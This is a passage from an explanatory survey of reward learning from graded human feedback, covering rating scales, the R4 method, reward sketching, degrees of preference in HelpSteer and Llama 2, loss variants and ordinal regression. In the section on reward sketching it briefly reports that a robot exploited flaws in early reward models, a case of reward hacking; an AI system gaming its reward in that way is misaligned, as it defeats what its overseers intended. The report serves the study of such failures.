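Two later methods build on this one. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating as both a class and a number, and learns how much weight to give each treatment. It reports better results than with fixed weights or only one treatment. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rating levels to guide the policy directly, on the reasoning that a good policy should differ more from badly rated behaviour than from well rated behaviour.

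### R4 compares ranks with ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), a method that uses the order of the levels instead of boundaries, much as language-model developers use ordinal losses for pairs of texts. R4 repeatedly draws one clip from each level, predicts each clip's return and ranks the clips by predicted return, starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's predicted rank and its rating.

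In an example from the paper, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has placed the best clip correctly and swapped the other two, so the loss is:

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Swapping the best clip with the worst would give a loss of 8/3, four times as large. An exact rank stays the same when a predicted reward changes slightly, so it would give the algorithm no direction for improvement. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks, which change gradually.

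Kharyal and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one. They call this set complete, because it contains the rater's true reward function, and minimal, because it contains only functions consistent with the ratings. The older loss can exclude the true reward function, since it discourages differences in return between clips at the same level. The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function, that the reward model can represent it, and that the rater never puts a clip in the wrong level.

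The guarantee does not determine which of the remaining reward functions the algorithm will find. For the robot arm, rewards of 2, −3 and 6 and rewards of 1, 0 and 6 both give a loss of zero but can lead to different behaviour. The learner therefore still relies on distances that the ratings did not supply.

Kharyal and colleagues show that, if raters make mistakes, the loss is lowest when a clip's predicted rank equals the average rating it would receive. The predicted order is then correct as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Their derivation ignores how mistakes affect which clips the algorithm samples together, but a simulation supports the conclusion. When they moved 80% of the ratings up or down by one level, R4 did about as well as the older method did with 10% moved.

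R4 also did better with error-free simulated ratings. In Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, agents trained with R4's rewards reached an average final score of 3,638, compared with 1,746 for the older method. Each method had only five runs, which varied widely, so the difference in final scores was not statistically significant, but the difference over the whole of training was.

### How many levels should a scale have?

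A scale with more levels can carry more information, but only if the rater uses them consistently. White and colleagues first tested different numbers of levels with a program that rated clips by their true reward. For a simulated two-legged walker, more levels gave better results, and five or six levels beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three levels beat comparisons, but adding more made performance worse. The program was perfectly consistent, so rater confusion cannot explain the decline. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced boundaries they gave the program caused it.

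One of the researchers also rated clips of a running robot, using scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that too many levels make it hard to attach a clear meaning to each one. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three training runs per scale and a single rater who knew how the method worked.

R4 appears to be less sensitive to the number of levels. In a simulated reaching task, its performance hardly changed as that number varied, while the older method's performance changed considerably. Raters can therefore choose their own scale. In Kharyal and colleagues' study with people, raters could even extend the scale as they went, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had seen before. The raters used between 4 and 12 levels.

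They also used some levels much more than others, and a few levels contained only one clip. White and colleagues warn that such imbalance can harm their method. R4 compensates by drawing from every level equally often, but a clip alone in its level is then drawn every time, so a mistake about it would have an unusually large effect.

### R4 with human raters

Eight people took part in that study. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which an arm has to move its tip to a target and keep it there, and six rated clips of Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. They rated 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the researchers trained the reward models on 100 randomly chosen ratings per person for each task.

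| Task | Average final score with R4 | With the older rating method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were significant, and R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. The study shows that R4 makes better use of human ratings than the older method, but it does not show that people should rate instead of compare, because it did not include a method that learns from comparisons.

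The instructions ranked behaviour from best (an arm that stays near the target) to worst (one that never approaches it), and seven of the eight raters had a background in computing. Even with more help than many raters would have, they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences the programmed reward does not capture. The raters could also have been inconsistent, and the study cannot distinguish these explanations because it scored the trained agents by the programmed reward.

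The raters reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they did not find the task hard. This average leaves out the first three participants because the researchers added the survey partway through the study. The raters were less sure how well they had done, rating their own success 4.86 out of 7 on average.

### Drawing progress over time

In reward sketching, the rater draws a curve over the recording, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide one rating among the steps. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used a scale from 0 to 1 for progress towards the goal in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, and reserved the top of the scale for frames in which the robot had achieved the goal.

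Cabi and colleagues report that one person could label hundreds of frames a minute. Labeling was slower in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), where 700 sketches took ten hours of contractors' time and produced about 25,000 reward values, or roughly 42 a minute.

People agreed on which moments in a video were better, but often drew their curves at different heights. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to match the order of the frames rather than their exact values. If a sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another in the same video, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. A separate rule kept the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7. A sketch is a quick way to make many comparisons, since a 20-second video of 200 frames contains 19,900 possible pairs.

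The researchers collected 894 sketches for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The reward models then labelled about 190 hours of recordings of the blocks and about 190 hours of the soft objects, and the robot learned from these labelled recordings without further practice. It lifted the block in 80% of trials, stacked it in 60% and lifted the cloth in 74%. With green objects it had never seen, it succeeded in 50% of lifting trials and 40% of stacking trials.

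Early reward models gave high scores to some unwanted behaviour, and the robot exploited this. People then sketched curves for the videos in which the robot did this, and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times in all.

Sketching suits tasks that move towards an end state. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same cycle, or for tasks where variable speed matters. Rating a whole clip may be more practical for these, and most of the tasks that White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues used involve walking, running or hopping.

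### Marking events instead of giving numbers

Even where progress is the right thing to measure, asking for it as a number may not be the best method. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had 12 annotators label 100 recordings of robots in different ways. Reviewers then checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions:

| What annotators marked | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
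|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Clumsy or failed stretches | 90% | 1.4 |
| The end of each subtask | 96% | 1.1 |
| Subtasks and clumsy or failed stretches | 90% | 1.5 |

Cao and colleagues chose the last method, because the ends of subtasks alone do not show failures along the way. A fixed rule turns the marks into a progress curve:

progress = (completed subtasks + progress in the current subtask) / total subtasks

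Suppose a robot is building a model airplane in nine subtasks. It has completed six and is halfway through inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9, then rises again once the robot starts to recover. Within an attempt, normal movement counts 20 times as much per second as clumsy movement. In a successful attempt with five seconds of each, normal movement would account for about 95% of the progress.

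The researchers decide how much reward to give for what the annotators report. This avoids differences in how high people draw their curves, but every subtask counts the same, and annotators cannot indicate that one matters more than another.

Cao and colleagues used the marks to train a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to predict progress in new recordings. The reward for each step is the change in predicted progress. Without discounting, a machine can't accumulate reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the same progress, because the gains and losses cancel. Vision-language models can also rate behaviour without any human labels.

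Predicting progress at each step is most useful when every performance succeeds, because a rating of the whole would then be the same each time. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding 12 successful recordings to 20 human demonstrations and training a robot to imitate them. One version gave more weight to steps where predicted progress rose, and the other weighted all steps equally. The weighted version completed a model airplane in 75% of trials and a model car in 67%, against 50% and 42% for the other. Each percentage comes from 12 trials, so each gap is three successes.

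### When does rating beat comparing?

White and colleagues tested both methods with 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. On average, they made 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. They found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

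However, the rating scale in this test had only two levels. The test therefore supports judging one clip at a time, but not using grades, and choosing among seven levels might take longer. People also judged more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute versus 14 when rating, because each comparison involves two clips.

Evidence on graded ratings from larger groups is scarce. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform where people can rate clips as good, average or bad. They recruited about 100 crowdworkers, but their large-scale experiments covered only comparisons. Most direct tests of graded ratings against comparisons use simulated raters.

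In the largest test by Kharyal and colleagues, a program provided the feedback while agents learned six tasks. Every method received the same number of labels, and a comparison counted as one label, so the methods that used comparisons needed twice as much viewing. The average final scores were:

| Task | R4 | Older rating method | Best of three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
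| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 beat the comparison methods on all six tasks with half as many clips. But the older rating method lost to the best comparison method on four of them, so the benefit of ratings depends heavily on how the algorithm uses them.

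The test also gave ratings an advantage they would not have with human raters. Early in training, the program sorted clips into as many as 17 levels, some only 5 or 10 points wide on a scale up to 1,000, and a person could hardly see such differences. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks, but the p-values they list meet their threshold only on the humanoid task.

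Metz and colleagues found no such clear winner when they simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, and the best type varied from one environment to another. Scores for groups of similar steps generally worked best, and they were less affected than ratings or comparisons when the researchers added errors. Each score already applies to a single kind of step, so there is no total to divide up, but such scores are difficult to collect from people.

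Ratings should have the advantage over comparisons when the rater's standards stay steady. In the time it takes to watch 100 clips, a rater can give 100 ratings or make 50 comparisons. If the ratings are spread evenly over four levels, they put 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs in order and leave 1,200 undecided, because both clips in those pairs have the same rating. If the rater's standards change during the session, many pairs can be wrong at once, whereas a mistaken comparison affects only one.

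Ratings should therefore work best when clips vary widely in quality and the rater has a steady standard, which may be true early in training. Once most clips would get the same rating, a rater can still separate them by comparing them. White and colleagues suggest using ratings to teach the general idea quickly and comparisons to refine it.

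## How do language-model developers use degrees of preference?

Language-model developers mostly ask raters to compare two responses to the same prompt, and many also ask how much better the preferred one is. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Raters wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to choose one. They then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

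The degree of preference indicates how predictable a rater's choice is. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of new helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7%, not far above chance, of those marked "negligibly better". Raters also agreed with each other more often when the difference was clearer.

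Most developers discard the degrees of preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common practice as reducing each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response. Meta again collected four degrees for Llama 3, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company merged the top two and discarded the pairs marked with the other two.

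### The HelpSteer scale

Much of the public research on degrees of preference uses the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company Nvidia. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters compared pairs of responses for the second dataset. They could choose among three degrees of preference for either response, coded from −3 to 3 without a zero. They could say that neither response was valid, but they could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

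The instructions tie each degree to a kind of fault:

| Degree | When raters should choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, but differ a little in clarity, formatting or taste |
| Better | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | Only one is correct, only one follows the instructions, or one is far more readable |

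Rules like these help raters use the scale consistently, but they also keep it from recording differences in importance between prompts. A wrong date in a quiz answer and a wrong dose in a medical answer would both make the other response "much better". Whitfill and Slocum tried to capture these differences with payments.

Three to five raters judged each pair. The researchers kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result, so a pair could end up tied if raters disagreed. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even these three labels were more than two points apart. They also excluded ties when training reward models, leaving 7,118 pairs.

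*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree. Raters of code needed experience as software engineers and were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these code labels scored 54.8% on the coding problems in JudgeBench, where only the correctness of a solution counts and guessing would score about 50%.

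The degrees may also depend on who recruits the raters. For general, science and code prompts, most labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while for multilingual prompts they cluster around a tie. One company supplied the raters for the first three groups and another for the fourth. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. If the first explanation is right, "better" means different things in different parts of the dataset.

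### Scores for separate qualities

HelpSteer2 raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing it with another. A developer can train a reward model to predict all five scores by regression, then combine them in a weighted sum. Someone who wants shorter answers could give verbosity a negative weight without collecting new labels. Each score also has a fixed meaning (a 4 for helpfulness means "perfectly helpful"), so developers can use the predicted scores to filter out poor training examples.

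The extra scores did not improve the overall reward. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher reward. A model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, while a weighted sum of all five predictions scored 92.4, even though the researchers had chosen the weights to maximise the RewardBench score.

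Subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's gives a rough degree of preference. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the preferences raters gave directly. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This additional information improved training. Language models trained with DPO on the comparisons scored 40.4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 32.6 for those trained on pairs derived from the helpfulness scores. On Arena-Hard, the results were 52.8 and 47.7.

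*Llama 2* separates qualities differently, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. Each model was better at predicting its own kind of label. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

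### Three adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss

Suppose a reward model currently puts the preferred response ahead by d points, so that d = r(better) − r(worse). The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the ordinary loss is −ln σ(d). Developers have added the degree of preference to this loss in three ways:

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

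scaled loss = −m ln σ(d)

soft-label loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

*Llama 2* used the margin loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, in which m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The soft-label loss assigns a probability p to each degree of preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* traces this loss to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and gives as examples a p of 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for the strongest degree.

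The slope of the loss determines how hard a training step pushes the two rewards apart. For a pair with a predicted lead of 1 point, the pushes are:

| Loss | Size of the push | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin, with m = 1 or 3 | σ(m − d) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled, with m = 1 or 3 | m(1 − σ(d)) | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Soft label, with p = 0.75 or 0.95 | p − σ(d) | 0.02 | 0.22 |

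The margin and scaled losses give similar pushes for the strong preference here, but they work differently. The margin loss treats the lead as m points smaller than it is, so it keeps pushing strongly until the lead is well above m. The scaled loss has the same effect as including each pair with a strong preference three times in the data. This gives strong preferences priority when the model can't satisfy all the preferences, without specifically requiring a larger lead. With the scaled loss, if one rater calls A "much better" and three others call B "slightly better", the model learns to score A and B equally.

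Only the soft-label loss sets a target for the lead. The push is zero when σ(d) equals p, which happens at a lead of 1.1 points for a slight preference and 2.9 for a strong one. Above that target, the push is negative and reduces the lead. For example, a label of "slightly better" gives a push of −0.13 when the lead is 2 points.

The losses also respond differently to serious mistakes. If the model scores the wrong response 3 points higher and the rater strongly prefers the other, the push is almost 1 with the margin loss and 2.86 with the scaled loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues see this as an advantage of scaling. They also warn that the margin loss can be large for a pair the model already ranks correctly, which might lead the model away from the correct prediction. But the push for that pair still increases the preferred response's lead, so any harm would have to come from its effect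 on other pairs.

In their tests, reward models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from the helpfulness model, which had scored 93.0, the ordinary loss produced a score of 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7, so only the scaled loss improved on the starting point. The gaps are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so luck may account for some of the difference.

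The margin loss improved Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs of responses with a clear difference. But Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Soft labels and the wisdom of the crowd

Liu and colleagues interpret each probability in the soft-label loss as the share of the population that would prefer the response. They assume that individual raters may be wrong but that their labels average out to the true share. The idea comes from a 1907 article by Francis Galton about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

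Under this assumption, a finer scale and a binary one lead to the same reward model if data are unlimited, but the finer scale needs less data to reach it. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With binary labels, 80% of raters give a 1 and 20% give a 0, so the labels have a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, coded as 0.5, the labels might be 60% ones and 40% ties. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

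Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels make a reward model less likely to fit noise. In their experiments comparing binary labels, three levels, five levels and exact probabilities, finer labels led to more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Including some ties also helped.

The weak point is the assumption that a degree of preference measures how many people share it. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake, a rater following the HelpSteer instructions would call the correct response only "slightly better", but coding that label as 0.75 implies that a quarter of people would prefer the misspelled one. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This would give the number a clear meaning, but raters would then be predicting other people's votes instead of reporting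 how much better they find the response.

### Learning the boundaries between degrees

The developer chooses the numbers in all three adjustments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns them from the data through ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

Let s be the difference in reward between two responses, r(A) − r(B). The method supposes that a rater forms an impression of this difference, equal to s plus some random noise, and that thresholds divide the range of possible impressions into one interval for each label. If the noise follows the logistic curve, the impression falls below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − s). The probability of the label whose interval runs from a to b is therefore:

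P = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

The lowest interval has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. With a single threshold at zero, the only possible labels are "A is better" and "B is better", and the probability of "A is better" is σ(s), as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose A is 1 point ahead and the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones at −0.5, −1.5 and −3:

| Label | Interval | Probability | Push on A's lead |
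|---|---|---|---|
| B is better, in any degree | Below −0.5 | 0.18 | −0.74 to −0.98 |
| Equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A is better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| A is much better | Above 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The probability P of "slightly better" is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The loss is −ln P, which is 1.41 if the rater chooses "slightly better" and 2.13 if the rater chooses "much better". A label of "slightly better" leaves the lead unchanged, because the lead of 1 is in the middle of that label's interval. For "much better", the loss simplifies to −ln σ(s − 3), which is the margin loss with a margin of 3. Here, though, training can change the 3 if another value fits the raters' labels better.

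Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. The algorithm learns the distances between thresholds and keeps them positive, so the thresholds stay in order. The main version places the thresholds symmetrically around zero, on the assumption that "much better" means the same whichever response wins.

Training may never converge without a further restriction, because if the model places every training pair in the correct interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds always reduces the loss. The method therefore adds a penalty for large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small.

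### How much did ordinal regression help?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested the method on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average RewardBench scores for the symmetric version and the three simpler losses were:

| Data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 |
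| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** |

Ordinal regression scored highest in three of the six cases, and a simpler loss outscored it in the other three. Across all six, it averaged about 2 percentage points more than the scaled loss, the best of the simpler losses. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with subtler errors, it beat the simpler losses in four of six cases and averaged about 1 point more than the margin loss.

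Each score comes from a single training run, so chance could explain many of these differences. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 after randomly moving between 25% and 100% of the labels up or down by one level. The scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels, and the highest came from moving every label. That range, a rough indication of how much scores vary, is almost as large as the method's lead over the margin loss with Llama.

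The paper presents this as robustness and claims that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie, and RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward. RewardBench is therefore a poor test of whether degrees of preference help. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who called it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, had other objections. For example, its correct and incorrect mathematical answers often have different formatting, so a model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

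A more direct test is whether the reward model can predict the degree of preference that raters chose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports in its text that the model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time on validation data from HelpSteer3. A table in the same paper gives 29.7% for 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset less than a quarter the size of HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer2 model got 60.2% of its training pairs exactly right, so it had apparently memorised many of them. Its 29.7% is also modest, because always answering "equal" would be right about 22% of the time, the share of HelpSteer2 pairs that are ties. Predictions were within one level of the correct label 85% of the time for HelpSteer3 and 72.5% for HelpSteer2.

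The paper also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the simpler losses. The best of these predicted 16.1% of the HelpSteer2 test labels exactly, and the paper concludes that rewards and thresholds have to be learned together. But always answering "equal" would score higher, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The procedure could move the thresholds but not rescale the rewards, so it may have failed because the rewards were on an unsuitable scale.

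Scale is also the problem with the paper's claim that ordinal regression makes errors 87% smaller. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 points for ordinal regression. These are raw reward gaps, and the two models use different scales. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would make its errors 90% smaller without changing any rankings, and the penalty on thresholds already keeps rewards small in ordinal regression. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap.

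The number of errors, which does not depend on the scale, fell from 433 to 282. However, 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would mean 91% accuracy, higher than the method's main results in three of the benchmark's four categories. The two analyses may have used different versions of the model.

### A probability for every score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades in the reward model's output. Instead of a single number, the model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to these digits as its next word. The probability that A is better than B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

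P(A over B) = sum over all scores s of p_A(s) × P(B scores below s)

If A is equally likely to get 6 or 8, and B is equally likely to get 5 or 7, A scores higher in three of the four combinations, so its probability of winning is 75%. The final reward is the average score, which is 7 for A and 6 for B. The spread of the scores shows how uncertain the model is, and a distribution with two peaks could represent raters who disagree.

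The method can also use a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response to tie the scores to absolute quality. Training then moves most of the probability to scores of 7 to 9 for a good response, 4 to 6 for a normal one and 1 to 3 for a bad one. Some of the training data can be plain comparisons without these labels.

The paper tested this on role-playing conversations, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

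| Method | Role-play data only | With unlabelled general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Score probabilities | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Score probabilities with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Using score probabilities alone was hardly better than using a margin, and adding quality labels raised the averages by another 1.1 to 2.1 points. But three of the four measures behind these averages check whether the highest- or lowest-scoring response has the right quality label, which favours a method trained on such labels. On general data, where an AI system assigned the labels and people made simple corrections, adding the labels improved results on two benchmarks at all four model sizes but lowered most scores on the other two.

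### Do better reward models produce better language models?

These tests of reward models matter only if a better reward model leads to a better language model. *Llama 2* asserts that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model carries over directly to the language model. One comparison by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues supports this. They trained the same language model with an older reward model, which scored 88.8 on RewardBench, and with their best new one, which scored 94.1. The new one led to higher scores on Arena-Hard (58.6 against 49.3) and AlpacaEval (43.8 against 38.2). The two reward models also differed in their starting model and training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the use of degrees.

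Wang, Zeng and colleagues found a clear exception. They used three reward models to train Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The oldest was the best one from HelpSteer2, and the other two came from the English and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | Its score on RM-Bench | Its score on JudgeBench | Final model on Arena-Hard | Final model on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
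| None (before training) | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

The multilingual reward model had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest of the three trained language models. It also beat the HelpSteer2 reward model on JudgeBench, so neither benchmark predicted how the trained models would rank.

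One possible reason is that RM-Bench gives higher scores to reward models that ignore style. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The final benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour longer answers. Each language model was also trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the one trained with multilingual rewards was given different questions.

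All three of these reward models used degrees of preference, so the experiment cannot show what degrees contribute. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested this more directly by building the ordinary, margin and scaled losses into DPO and training on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. The final models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of almost 3 points, and 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval. These differences are too small to support the claim that strength of preference matters, although the researchers treat the scaled version's lead on two of three benchmarks as evidence for it.

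The choice of training algorithm had a much larger effect. With the same reward model, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reached 58.6 on Arena-Hard, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, reached 85.0.

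## Can a graded reward be derived from words, faces, clicks or measured results?

People's preferences don come as a formula, so a designer who wants a numerical reward has to construct one. The designer can ask people for scores, but can also use things people produce anyway, such as remarks, facial expressions and clicks, or physical results such as distance and time. Each of these other sources needs a rule for turning it into a number, and the rule determines how much one thing counts relative to another.

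### Uneven stakes and long delays

Suppose an office program makes a million small decisions a year, each worth one cent to its user, and one decision worth $10,000. Together, the small decisions are worth as much as the large one. But a random sample of 1,000 decisions has only a 0.1% chance of including the large one. If the sample does include it, its reward will be a million times the usual size and may wipe out what the algorithm has learned from the rest.

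The designer can train on the large decision more often and shrink its reward to compensate. If that decision makes up half of the training examples, it occurs about 500,000 times as often as in real use, so its reward becomes $10,000 / 500,000, or two cents. The small decisions occur half as often as in real use, so their reward doubles, also to two cents. All rewards are now the same size, and each kind of decision still has the right overall weight. But repeating one example doesn't provide new ones, so if a serious decision comes up once a year, the program has to practise on simulations or rely on what it learned from smaller decisions.

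Some results also arrive too late to use as rewards. A decision about which medical research to fund, for example, may not show its benefits for 40 years, so the reward has to include someone's forecast of the long-term results. That person can watch the immediate results before giving a score, but their foresight then limits the program's.

Forecasts also hide small differences. If a person forecasts the results of two options separately, with a typical error of 10 points each, the gap between the forecasts has a typical error of about 14 points, so a true difference of 1 point wouldn't be noticeable. Asking directly which option is better avoids part of this error, because the person can ignore everything the choice doesn't affect.

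### Splitting a remark in two

People can specify what their feedback is about when they give it in words, but not when they give only a score. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, split each remark into its subject and how favourable it is. They collected remarks from 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see their values. After each round, the teacher could type anything.

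| Remark | Subject | Favourability |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | The shapes just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The shapes in that corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow shapes | −16 |

To find the subject, a classifier first decides whether the remark judges what the learner did, names a better action or describes the shapes. Word lists then pick out the colours, shapes and corners. For favourability, a program designed for social media posts rates the wording from −1 to 1, and the researchers multiply the result by 30. A regression then looks for the values that best explain all the remarks so far:

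favourability = average value of the shapes the remark is about + noise

The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for every kind of shape, so values between about −10 and 10 are likely at first. The assumed noise variance is only 0.5. If the first remark is the one about light-blue squares, their estimated value becomes 13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5), or about 12.7.

Praise for past behaviour is harder to assign. Suppose the learner has collected equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles, and the first remark is "Keep it up excellent". The estimates for both rise to about 16.3, because the remark doesn't show which the teacher liked. Later remarks about different mixtures can separate the two estimates, just as ratings of different clips can separate the movements in them.

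These estimates are all above 10, the most a shape could be worth. The favourability score measures how positive the words are, but the regression treats it as an almost exact measurement of value. A teacher might call two shapes "good" when one is worth 3 points and the other 9. Someone who writes "excellent" out of habit will also seem to care more than someone who writes "fine".

A second version of the algorithm makes assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid. If a remark names something without judging it, such as "pink circles", this version counts it as praise worth +15. It also lowers its estimates for everything the remark didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. Sumers and colleagues compared both versions with a neural network that predicted the values directly from the remarks and the learner's behaviour. They paired 148 new teachers with one of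 these three learners:

| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Uses only what the remark states | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Also uses what the remark leaves unsaid | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

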